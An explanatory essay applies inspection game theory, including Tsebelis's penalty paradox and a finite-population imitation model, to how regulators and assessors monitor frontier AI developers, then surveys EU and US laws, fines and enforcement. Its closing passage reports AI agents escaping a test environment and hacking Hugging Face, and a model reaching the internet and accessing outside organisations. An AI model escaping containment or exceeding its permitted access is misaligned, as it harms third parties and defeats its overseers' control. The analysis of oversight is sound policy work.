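# The inspection game's deterrence threshold and the monitoring of AI developers

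## The inspection game and its penalty paradox

An inspection game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. One side must follow a rule but would gain by breaking it. The other side can check for violations, but each check takes resources. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the first such games to the Cold War, when researchers asked how an inspector with a limited number of visits should spread them over time to catch a breach of an arms treaty. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists tax audits, fare evasion and environmental pollution among the later uses.

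The same model is relevant to safety rules for companies that develop advanced AI. If almost all of these developers comply today, that might protect compliance, since a lone violator is conspicuous and other developers have few bad examples to copy. It might also undermine compliance, since monitors who keep finding nothing may stop looking, and a developer who expects no inspection has less reason to follow the rules. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) supports the second possibility. It found that when there are very few inspectors, violation tends to take over if it starts rare and to die out if it starts common. Whether this result applies to AI depends on the model's assumptions, most of which are already present in the ordinary two-player game.

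### Two players and four payoffs

Take one person who can violate or comply, and one inspector who can inspect or stay idle. They choose without seeing each other's choice. Four quantities determine what each of them gets, in a notation that Ishikawa and Fontanari share with Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*:

- g is the gain from a violation
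- p is the penalty for a violator whom the inspector catches
- k is the cost of an inspection
- r is the inspector's reward for a catch

The inspected person's payoffs are:

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | g − p | g |
| Comply | 0 | 0 |

The inspector's payoffs are:

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| Person violates | r − k | 0 |
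| Person complies | −k | 0 |

The penalty exceeds the gain (p > g > 0), so nobody would violate if inspection were certain. The reward exceeds the cost (r > k > 0), so an inspector who knew of a violation would catch it. An idle inspector gets zero in both rows, so the game makes the strong assumption that inspectors lose nothing when a violation goes unnoticed.

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. None of the four cells is an equilibrium. If the inspector inspects, the person does better to comply, but if the person complies, the inspector saves k by not inspecting. If the inspector doesn't inspect, the person does better to violate, and if the person violates, the inspector does better to inspect. Rauhut and Junker compare this to a penalty kick in football, where the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker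 has chosen and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side. A player whose choice is predictable loses, so each has to mix the two options at random.

The right mixture follows from a condition of indifference. Let x be the probability that the person violates and y the probability that the inspector inspects. An inspector who inspects can expect

x(r − k) + (1 − x)(−k) = xr − k

and an idle one gets 0. The inspector is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires x\* = k/r. A violator can expect

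y(g − p) + (1 − y)g = g − yp

against 0 for compliance, and these are equal when y\* = g/p. The pair (k/r, g/p) is the only equilibrium of the game. The violation probability depends only on the inspector's payoffs, and the inspection probability only on the violator's.

If g = 4, p = 10, k = 1 and r = 4, the person violates 25% of the time and the inspector inspects 40% of the time. Both break even at these rates. Four inspections cost 4 in total and produce on average one catch worth 4. A violator gains 4 from every violation and is penalized 10 for 40% of them, which averages to a penalty of 4 per violation.

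If the penalty doubles to 20, violators lose 4 on average at the old inspection rate, so people start to comply. Inspectors then find a violation on fewer than one visit in four, lose money, and cut back. They have reason to keep cutting back until they inspect 20% of the time, when violators break even again. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged.

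| Change to the example | Violation rate (k/r) | Inspection rate (g/p) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 40% |
| Penalty p doubled to 20 | 25% | 20% |
| Gain g halved to 2 | 25% | 20% |
| Reward r doubled to 8 | 12.5% | 40% |
| Inspection cost k halved to 0.5 | 12.5% | 40% |

### Becker, Tsebelis and the penalty that does nothing

This is awkward for the standard economic account of deterrence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as an ordinary choice: a person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offences therefore fall if either the chance of conviction or the punishment rises. Becker also noticed that the two have different prices. Police and courts use up resources, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one pocket to another. If offenders care only about the average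 penalty, society does best to make convictions very rare and punishments very heavy. In the example, a 40% chance of paying 10 and a 10% chance of paying 40 both cost the violator 4 on average, and the second needs a quarter of the inspections. (Becker did not recommend this without limit. For offenders who like risk, he found that both the chance and the punishment should stay at moderate values.)

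In the inspection game, a penalty of 40 lowers the inspection rate to 10% but doesn't reduce violations, because the inspectors cut back enough to offset the penalty's whole deterrent effect.

The political scientist George Tsebelis built his criticism of Becker on this point in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989). He compared deciding whether to go out without an umbrella when it may rain with deciding whether to speed when the police may be about. Staying at home does not change the chance of rain, but when drivers slow down, the chance of meeting the police falls, because police who find no speeders turn to other work. Tsebelis called it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy to treat the police like the weather, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island. He proved that in equilibrium a higher penalty leaves violations unchanged and lowers enforcement, and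 that the same holds for rewarding people who obey. He advised anyone who wants fewer violations that "the payoffs to be modified are those of the monitoring agency". A later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), takes its title from this conclusion. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for the general pattern in which one side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same tension for an AI model that answers questions and a second one that audits the answers.

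Tsebelis had little empirical support for his theorem, and he called that support indirect. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which concluded that the evidence could not confirm a deterrent effect of penalties. That conclusion is consistent with his theorem, but poor data could also explain it. In the laboratory, Rauhut and Junker found that heavier punishment reduced violations as well as inspections.

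The theoretical objections seem to me more telling than the empirical ones.

 

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. If the authority in the example announces an inspection rate of 41% and keeps to it, violation loses money and everyone complies. With the penalty at 20, a rate of 21% is enough. A higher penalty then works much as Becker thought, by lowering the inspection rate needed for full compliance. Tsebelis had argued that moving first would not help because police who see no violations will want to relax, but this applies only if they can abandon the announced rate. An inspector may not need a formal commitment. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, found that an inspector who looks ahead does as well as one who can commit, provided the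 population does not look ahead.

Commitment restores deterrence only if whoever makes it wants compliance. Under the payoffs in the table, an inspector who earns r for each violation caught and loses nothing from those missed would rather commit to an inspection rate slightly below 40%. Everyone then violates, and the inspector earns almost 1.2 per encounter, compared with a loss of about 0.4 when inspecting often enough to secure full compliance.

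Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also restrict the paradox to sufficiently small changes in payoffs, even when both sides move at once. With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 3, for instance, violating is worthwhile even when inspection is certain, so everybody does it. Raising the penalty from 3 to 10 cuts violation from 100% to 25%, but raising it beyond 10 has no further effect on the violation rate.

The paradox also requires that the inspector's payoffs not depend on the penalty. In the version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe, the inspector collects the fine and loses an amount equal to the violator's profit whenever a violation goes undetected. If inspections always detect violations, the equilibrium violation rate is the inspection cost divided by the sum of that profit and the fine. With a cost of 1, a profit of 4 and a fine of 10, the rate is about 7%, and doubling the fine lowers it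 to about 4%. Tsebelis's advice still holds in this version because the fine works through the inspector's payoffs, but his claim that larger penalties don't reduce violations fails.

### From probabilities to shares of a population

Few people decide at random whether to break a rule, and evolutionary game theory offers a reading of the equilibrium that doesn't require them to. It replaces the two players with two populations, in which each member always takes the same action. The violation rate x is then the fraction of the inspected population that violates, and the inspection rate y is the fraction of inspectors who inspect. An x of 25% can mean that 250 people out of 1,000 always violate and the other 750 never do. John Nash had already suggested such a reading in his 1950 dissertation, in a passage that Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011) quote in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary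 Stability*. His participants didn't need full knowledge of the game or complex reasoning, only experience of which strategies worked well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that "evolutionary" often refers to cultural rather than biological change, with more successful behaviour becoming more common. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, behaviour spreads by imitation. At each step, the computer picks one member of each population at random and lets the two play, then does the same with a second pair. If the second violator or complier did better than the first, the first may copy the second, and the same goes for the two inspectors. Players never adopt a strategy that nobody on their own side is using.

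The probability of copying is the difference between the two payoffs divided by Δ, the largest of g, p − g, k and r − k. In the example, Δ is 6. A violator who has just been penalized has a payoff of −6 and is certain to copy a complier, whose payoff is 0. A complier copies an uncaught violator with probability 4/6. An inspector who found nothing copies an idle inspector with probability 1/6, and an idle inspector copies one who caught a violator with probability 1/2.

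In very large populations the luck of individual encounters averages out, and the shares follow a smooth path. The replicator equation describes that path: the share of a strategy grows when the strategy pays better than the average in its population. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a proof that imitation leads to this equation in the limit of large numbers. For the inspection game there are two of them:

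dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − yp) / Δ

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(rx − k) / (αΔ)

Here α is the population ratio, the number of inspectors divided by the number of people they inspect. The last bracket in each numerator is the expected profit from violating or from inspecting, which the indifference condition set to zero. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) appear because copying needs both strategies to be present, so nothing changes if everyone already does the same thing.

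Tsebelis expected short-sighted players of this kind to reach the same equilibrium as rational ones. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that under the replicator equations, the two rates instead circle indefinitely around that equilibrium, (k/r, g/p). Each rate's average over a full cycle equals its equilibrium value, so the penalty paradox still holds on average.

Real populations are finite, so luck does not average out completely, and the random variation that results is called demographic noise. Suppose that only one of ten inspectors still inspects. If that inspector visits a complier, loses k and copies a colleague who doesn't inspect, inspection disappears. It can't return, because people only copy strategies they see. Fixation is the state in which every member of a population uses the same strategy. Under pure imitation, a finite population always reaches fixation eventually, however long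 it cycles first, so the equilibrium mixture of 25% and 40% is at most temporary.

### Whom the deterrence threshold deters

Ishikawa and Fontanari call k/r the deterrence threshold and g/p the inspection threshold. The deterrence threshold is the violation rate at which the average reward from an inspection equals its cost. Below it, inspectors are deterred from inspecting. In the example, an inspection costs 1 and brings in an average of 0.4 when 10% of the population violates and 2 when 50% does. The name is easy to misread as the violation rate at which violators begin to hold back, or below which deterrence has worked, but violators respond to g/p. They do better to comply when more than 40% of inspectors inspect, and better to violate when fewer do.

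A low violation rate therefore does not show that deterrence is secure. If 10% violate and 10% of inspectors inspect, a violator expects to gain 3 and an inspector who inspects expects to lose 0.6, so imitation increases violation and reduces inspection. Inspection becomes worthwhile again only once violation exceeds 25%, and it can recover then only if some inspectors are still inspecting for others to copy.

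### Developers and monitors

Applied to AI safety rules, the game has developers on the inspected side and monitors, who might be regulators or outside assessors, on the other. A violation could be the release of a model without a test that a law or the company's own safety policy requires. The gain g would be mainly the time and money saved, and p a fine or the loss of customers' trust. Inspection could be third-party assessment of a company's safety and security practices, the subject of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), or the closer arrangement in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Tsebelis's own examples included regulated industries, so this is not a large extension. But the payoff tables assume that an inspection always uncovers a violation, which is doubtful for something as hard to test as an advanced AI model. Kolokoltsov and colleagues allow for misses with a detection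 probability λ. Adding λ to the tables above changes the deterrence threshold to k/(λr) and the inspection threshold to g/(λp). If monitors catch only half of the violations they look for, inspection in the example isn't worthwhile until 50% of developers violate, and violation remains worthwhile until 80% of monitors inspect.

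## What the finite-population model shows

Once both populations have reached fixation, the inspected people all violate or all comply, and the inspectors all inspect or all stay idle, which gives four possible end states. Ishikawa and Fontanari asked how likely these end states are and what changes the odds. The answer depends largely on which strategy loses all its users first.

### From single encounters to two equations

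Take the inspected side first. Violators gain a member when a complier compares payoffs with a violator who escaped inspection, and copies. In a large population the comparison has probability x(1 − x)(1 − y), and copying then has probability g/Δ. Violators lose a member when one of them, just penalized, compares payoffs with a complier. That has probability x(1 − x)y, and copying follows with probability (p − g)/Δ. Subtracting the losses from the gains gives the expected change in the number of violators per step:

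x(1 − x)[(1 − y)g − y(p − g)] / Δ = x(1 − x)(g − yp) / Δ

On the other side, idle inspectors copy colleagues who have just caught someone, and inspectors who found nothing copy idle colleagues. The expected change in the number who inspect is

y(1 − y)[x(r − k) − (1 − x)k] / Δ = y(1 − y)(rx − k) / Δ

Both expressions give numbers of people, which become shares when the first is divided by N, the number of inspected people, and the second by M, the number of inspectors. At every step, one member of each side gets a chance to copy. One inspector out of 10 is a much larger share than one inspected person out of 1,000, so the smaller side's shares can change faster. This accounts for the factor 1/α in the inspectors' replicator equation.

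Players compare payoffs from single encounters, not average payoffs. A complier who looks at a violator who wasn't caught sees the gain but not the risk. Average payoffs drive the dynamics only because the probability of copying is proportional to the payoff gap. Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, use the same rule for tax evasion and credit it to Schlag. If the copying probability isn't proportional to the gap, the replicator equation no longer follows, as Fontanari shows, and the numbers in the examples below would change.

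### What stays constant around the cycle

In the running example (g = 4, p = 10, k = 1, r = 4), the violation rate cycles around 25% and the inspection rate around 40%. Andreozzi (2002), in *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law*, had already found such cycles for two large populations, with an average violation rate equal to the Nash value. Ishikawa and Fontanari add the population ratio α, which changes the cycle's shape a great deal but doesn't move its centre.

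To find that shape, divide one replicator equation by the other. Time and Δ drop out, and the terms separate:

α [g/y − (p − g)/(1 − y)] dy = [(r − k)/(1 − x) − k/x] dx

Integrating both sides shows that one quantity keeps the same value all the way around:

H = y^(αg) · (1 − y)^(α(p − g)) · x^k · (1 − x)^(r − k)

The starting rates x0 and y0 determine the value of H, which determines the orbit. The population repeats the same loop, however wide or narrow, without converging to the equilibrium in the middle.

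α enters H only as a multiplier of g and p − g. Cutting the number of inspectors to a tenth therefore changes the orbit exactly as cutting both the gain and the penalty to a tenth would. "Few inspectors" has no meaning apart from the payoffs: if violators have a great deal at stake compared with inspectors, α must be much smaller before inspectors count as few.

### How chance ends the cycle

Chance keeps shifting a finite population from one orbit to another. Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, calculated the average direction of these shifts in the simplest game of this cyclic kind, with two populations of equal size and payoffs of +1 and −1. When players compare themselves with one other player, the average shift is outwards, to wider orbits, which bring the population closer to losing a strategy. Payoffs move the population around an orbit, but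 the outward shift comes from chance and is exactly as large as it would be if payoffs had no effect.

This is a property of the learning rule. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2007), in *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, studied the same game under a Moran process, in which a strategy spreads according to how its payoff compares with the average of its whole population. Large populations then drift inwards. With 100 players on each side, fewer than one simulation in a thousand had lost a strategy after 100 generations, and the expected time to a loss grew exponentially with population size. Under pairwise imitation the time grows only in proportion to population size, as Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, found in simulations of another cyclic game. So the quick endings in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model rest on the assumption that people look at one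 peer at a time. If they judged themselves against the average, large populations could go on cycling for a very long time. (Claussen found that the comparison must also be nonlinear for this to happen.)

### When inspectors are very few

As α goes to zero, inspectors respond almost at once to the current violation rate, which barely changes in the meantime. If the rate is above k/r, inspecting has the higher payoff and nearly all inspectors do it. If it is below k/r, nearly all of them stop.

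The orbit becomes nearly rectangular. Suppose violation starts at 10% in the running example. Inspection falls to almost zero, and violation climbs to about 46%, as calculated from H. Inspection then returns all at once, and violation falls back to 10%. Nearly all inspectors are idle for about 60% of each cycle and nearly all are active for the other 40%, so the average inspection rate is still 40%.

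Inspection starts to grow once violation reaches 25%, the level at which inspecting becomes worthwhile, but from such a tiny share that violation reaches 46% before the growth becomes visible. In an infinite population, inspection can always recover from a tiny share, but in a finite one the last active inspector may stop before that happens, and violation then continues past 46% to 100%.

A start above k/r leads to the opposite outcome. All the inspectors end up inspecting, and once no idle inspector remains, none can learn to be idle. Violators can then expect a penalty every time, and they die out.

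Together these make up the rare-strategy result. When there are very few inspectors, violation takes over if it starts below k/r and dies out if it starts above. Ishikawa and Fontanari point out that neither the gain g nor the penalty p affects which outcome occurs. Their model agrees with Tsebelis in that respect, but it does not have his stable mixture of violators and compliers.

How few is "very few"? H gives an idea. Taking logarithms, the quantity

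α[4 ln y + 6 ln(1 − y)] + ln x + 3 ln(1 − x)

stays constant in the running example. Let 10% of the population violate at the start and half of the inspectors inspect. Inspection is at its lowest when violation passes 25% on the way up. Between the start and that moment, the part with x rises from −2.62 to −2.25, by 0.37. The part with y must fall by the same amount, so the bracket after α must fall by 0.37/α: by 3.7 if α is 0.1, but by 37 if α is 0.01. Logarithms turn a difference of that kind into an enormous ratio. For a population of 1,000, the results are:

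| Population ratio α | Inspectors | Lowest number still inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 246 |

These figures come from the deterministic equations, not from simulations, so they leave out random variation, but they still show where it matters. With 10 inspectors, a low point of 0.0002 means that inspection is almost certain to disappear on the first swing. With 50, it could survive or disappear. With 100, it has a fair chance of surviving the first swing, and with 1,000 it is in no immediate danger.

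Inspection also collapses quickly. With 10 inspectors and 10% violation, the odds that a given inspector is active fall by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 steps. Even if nobody inspects, violation takes about 1,650 steps to grow from 10% to 25%, so inspection disappears long before it would be worthwhile again.

### "Rare" means below the threshold

Ishikawa and Fontanari describe their most paradoxical finding as the dominance of the initially rare strategy. This is misleading, because the outcome depends on whether the violators' initial share is below k/r, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With k/r at 25%, violators who start as 30% of the population are a minority, yet the model predicts that they die out in the limit of few inspectors. If inspection were expensive enough to put k/r at 80%, violators could start as a 70% majority and take over completely.

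The slogan probably comes from Vieira and Fontanari's game, where the threshold is one half, so being below the threshold is the same as being in the minority.

The prediction for the 30% minority also requires inspectors to be scarcer than the prediction for the 10% minority does. At 30%, the average profit from an inspection is only 0.2, so inspection grows slowly. With 10 inspectors per 1,000 people and half of them active at the start, H gives a peak of about 7.5 active inspectors, followed by a low of about 1.1. The orbit comes closer to losing all its active inspectors than all its idle ones, but either could happen. At one inspector per 1,000 people, say 100 inspectors for 100,000 people, the number of idle inspectors falls to about 0.5 on the first swing, and compliance becomes the more likely outcome. Close to the threshold, therefore, the rule is reliable only in the limit.

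### The simulations

To see what happens away from the limit, Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated a population of 1,000 with varying numbers of inspectors, half of whom inspected at the start. They tried starting violation rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 80%, and penalties of 10 and 100, with the other payoffs as in the running example. They ran each setting 100,000 times, stopping each run when everyone on each side behaved the same way, and recorded the share of runs in which violation had died out.

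At small population ratios, violation tended to take over when its starting rate was low and to die out when it was high, as the theory predicts. Ishikawa and Fontanari explain the result for low starting rates much as above. In their account, inspectors soon stop inspecting, and the slower population then turns to violation because it goes unpunished.

The simulations support the mechanism better than they support the exact position of the threshold. Of the four starting rates, only 10% lies below k/r, and only 30% can be used to separate the effect of starting below the threshold from that of starting in the minority. A population of 1,000 also makes it hard to get near the limit, which requires inspectors to be a tiny fraction of the population but numerous enough that single encounters don't decide everything. At the smallest ratio simulated there were two inspectors, so one switch by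 one inspector can settle the outcome for all 1,000 people. Ishikawa and Fontanari say that chance is then too strong for a clean interpretation.

At larger ratios, the starting rate made practically no difference, and violation died out more often when there were more inspectors. H helps to explain why the starting rate stops mattering. With 100 inspectors and a 10% start, the number of active inspectors falls to about 8 and, later in the loop, the number of idle ones falls to about 20. With a 50% start, they fall to about 5 and 15. In both cases, every strategy can survive the first loop, and after a few loops chance has removed most of the difference between the two starts.

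For AI, this would mean that if the ratio of monitors to developers is large enough, near-universal compliance neither raises nor lowers the risk of later violations. The number of monitors would matter much more than the number of developers currently violating the rules.

The scoring calls for some caution because the simulations count every run that ends without violators as a success, whatever the inspectors are doing. In one such end state, everybody complies and every inspector keeps inspecting. Each inspector pays k per inspection and never finds a violation, but has no idle colleague to copy. Real inspectors would surely notice that they could stop, and if they did stop, a few new violators could spread again.

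### Heavy penalties, light penalties and the dangerous middle

In finite populations, penalties do matter, but a larger penalty doesn't always reduce violation. Ishikawa and Fontanari varied the gain and the penalty in a second set of simulations, with 1,000 people, 100 inspectors and both rates starting at 50%. For a fixed gain, violation almost always died out if the penalty was very large or barely larger than the gain. It was most likely to persist at penalties in between. They call this a U-shaped policy landscape.

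Heavy penalties succeed, contrary to the penalty paradox, and light ones also succeed, which seems to go against common sense. Both results are easier to understand by looking at which strategy comes closest to disappearing, and when. The table uses H with a gain of 4 and the inspectors' payoffs from the running example. Its columns follow the order of events in the first loop.

| Penalty | Fewest idle inspectors (of 100) | Then fewest violators (of 1,000) | Then fewest active inspectors (of 100) |
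|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 71 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | 78 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 8 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 47 | 0.3 | under 0.001 |

With a penalty of 5, violation stays attractive until 80% of inspectors inspect. Violation remains common long enough for all the inspectors to start inspecting, so the idle strategy vanishes and violators can only lose from then on. With a penalty of 100, violators who meet an inspector abandon violation so readily that the last violator disappears while inspection is still common.

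A penalty of 50 makes violation rare but does not eliminate it. About eight violators remain, too few to keep inspection profitable, so inspection disappears and violation spreads again. This is the same rare-strategy mechanism as before, except that here the penalty itself has made violation rare. A regulator who raised the fine from 5 to 50 would probably fail to deter violation, whereas the lower fine would probably have succeeded.

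Ishikawa and Fontanari attribute the success of very heavy penalties partly to Δ, which divides every copying probability in the model. When p is large, Δ equals p − g, so inspectors, whose payoffs are small by comparison, hardly ever switch. But Δ divides the violators' copying probabilities too, so a larger Δ alone would mainly slow everything down. The ratio between the payoffs is decisive. With a penalty of 100, a penalized violator who compares payoffs with a complier is 96 times as likely to copy as an unsuccessful inspector who compares payoffs with an idle one. This fits their finding that a small ratio of gain to penalty isn't enough, and that the penalty also had to be large in absolute terms. With a penalty of only 10, reducing the gain did not reliably eliminate violation.

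Both ends of the U have drawbacks. Light penalties work slowly, because a violator who is certain to be penalized loses only p − g each time and has little reason to change. If every inspector inspects, reducing violation from 50% to 5% takes about 40 times as long with a penalty of 4.1 as with a penalty of 10. With heavy penalties, if a few violators survive the low point, violation comes back much higher than before. On the deterministic orbit, it peaks at about 93% with a penalty of 100, but only just above 50% with a penalty of 10. Ishikawa and Fontanari note that anyone who wanted to keep the peak low should not raise the penalty that far.

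They nevertheless conclude that policy should aim for one of the extremes. That seems too strong for a result from one population ratio and one starting point. The U-shape also disappears in their limit of very few inspectors, because the penalty no longer affects the outcome.

### The same effect in a game about lying

The rare-strategy effect first appeared in Vieira and Fontanari's model of deception. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies. A receiver then decides whether to believe the report. The sender wins if the receiver gets the coin wrong, and the receiver wins otherwise. As in the inspection game, every strategy has a counter-strategy, so the strategy frequencies cycle in an infinite population. The model has equal numbers of senders and receivers, and the two roles differ only in their stakes, the gap between winning and losing.

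Players in the role with more at stake copy successful strategies more readily, so their population changes faster and settles on one strategy first. The slower population can then adopt the best reply, so the faster one tends to lose. For instance, if senders all end up telling the truth, receivers learn to believe them. Vieira and Fontanari found that the slower role's advantage becomes a certainty as populations grow.

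The advantage of the rarer strategy, by contrast, fades as the populations grow. Suppose receivers are much slower than senders and only 10% of them are believers at the start. Because most receivers disbelieve, lying fails and truth-telling takes over among the senders. Belief is then the better reply, and the share of believers grows from 10% to 100%. Violators benefit from the collapse of inspection for the same reason. Vieira and Fontanari simulated 100 to 800 players in each role and measured how slow receivers had to be, relative to senders, for truth-telling and belief to win with a given probability. The range of relative speeds in which this happened shrank roughly as 1/ln N, where N is the number of players in each role. The range would vanish in an infinitely large population, because a larger population is more likely to survive the first swing and pass through the opposite state,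 in which believers are common.

A logarithm grows very slowly, though. Going from 100 players to a million only cuts 1/ln N to a third.

H suggests a similar pattern for the inspection game. With the same 10% start and two inspectors per 100 people, there must be about 570 inspectors for one to remain active at the low point. With one per 100, there must be about 58,000, who would be watching 5.8 million people. The rare-strategy result is therefore a finite-size effect in principle, but where inspectors are scarce it would persist in populations far larger than any industry. The fact that it disappears in the infinite limit is no reason to dismiss it for AI, where the numbers are small. However, the averages behind H mean little when there are only a handful of players.

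### What must hold for the result to apply to AI

The argument that near-universal compliance leads to a later collapse needs four premises. Each supports a different step, and the argument can fail if any one of them is false.

1. There are several developers and several monitors, and on each side they copy those who do better. The model has no other way for behaviour to spread. It also treats the violation rate as something that can change gradually, whereas with eight developers the lowest rate above zero is already 12.5%.

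2. Monitors adapt much faster than developers. Inspection has to collapse before violation has grown enough to make it worthwhile again. In the model this follows from the small number of inspectors. If the two sides change at similar speeds, the starting violation rate hardly affects the outcome.

3. Monitors earn their reward by the catch. They also lose nothing if a violation goes unnoticed, so a low violation rate makes them stop. A monitor who receives the same fee whatever the result has no deterrence threshold at k/r.

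4. A strategy that nobody uses never returns. In the running example, violation would turn back at about 46% if even a minute amount of inspection survived, and it reaches 100% only because inspection cannot start again from nothing. Meacci and colleagues drop this premise in their tax model by letting some people begin or stop evading without copying anyone. A single monitor who decided to resume inspections once violations became common would have the same effect here.

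## How many developers and monitors there are

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 people on the inspected side. Far fewer companies build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four American advocacy groups, names five: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, and adding them gives eight. A looser definition might give two dozen. All of these numbers are too small for chance effects to average out.

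Monitors are harder to count than developers. Many organisations watch developers, but most cannot penalize them, and each law gives that power to one or two authorities.

### Whom the rules cover

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test and secure these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

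A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. More than 20 companies signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The number of signatories is a poor measure of N because many are small firms whose models are far below the systemic-risk threshold.

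California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. This group is narrow by design. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, presented the bill as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies.

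New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois followed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws and finds the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, says California still has to decide, among other design questions, which companies to cover. If N is eight, adding or dropping one company changes the population by an eighth.

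| Law | Main enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

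### Fines and gains

The inspection game assumes that the penalty exceeds the gain, but these fines may not. The smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover has about $500 million in annual revenue, or $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. The European maximum is about 11 days' revenue for any company large enough that the fine's €15 million floor doesn't apply.

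Suppose that skipping a required test brings a release forward and adds a week's revenue, or 1.9% of the annual total. With the maximum European fine, g/p is then 0.64, so violating pays unless at least 64% of monitors inspect. If the shortcut adds two weeks' revenue, the gain exceeds the fine and violating pays even when inspection is certain. If only the Californian fine applies, one week's revenue is enough to exceed it. When the gain exceeds the fine, there is no cycle, and the deterrence threshold does not affect what developers do.

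These figures leave out what a company can lose besides the fine, such as customers, staff and freedom from court orders. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California's attorney general has also asked a court to make OpenAI give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. Surrendering the profit would by itself only make the penalty p equal to the gain g, so a violator who is caught would break even and one who escapes would still gain. Any further loss would put p above g, however large g is. The model applies in California only if p consists mostly of losses other than the statutory fine.

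### Who can inspect and who can punish

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53, while the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports.

Other monitors can inspect developers but can't fine them. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models, and embedded assessors such as METR and Apollo Research work inside a developer under an agreement with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers gave assessors more access, it was usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

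The number of monitors, M, depends on what a monitor must be able to do. Perhaps eight or ten organisations examine frontier developers, about as many as there are developers. If all of them count as monitors, the population ratio α is around 1, far from the limit of very few inspectors. If a monitor must be able to impose a fine under a given law, M is 1.

Neither count fits the model well. If M is eight or ten, the monitors are too different to copy one another. A METR researcher who sees the AI Office benefit from an investigation can't start issuing information requests, and the AI Office can't sign an assessor's contract. If M is one, imitation is undefined because the model draws a second inspector for comparison at every step, and the formulas in Ishikawa and Fontanari's appendix divide by M − 1, which is zero. A sole enforcer can still change its behaviour by learning from its own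 experience or planning ahead, but the model covers neither.

State attorneys general come closest to a population of similar monitors. They hold similar offices and can watch what happens to one another's cases. But they often act together instead of imitating one another. In August 2026, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were jointly demanding answers from the company. In the model, 15 offices that decide as a group are closer to one monitor than to 15.

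### The enforcement record to December 2026

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

Most of the later enforcement resulted from events in the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its experimental models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions.) Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

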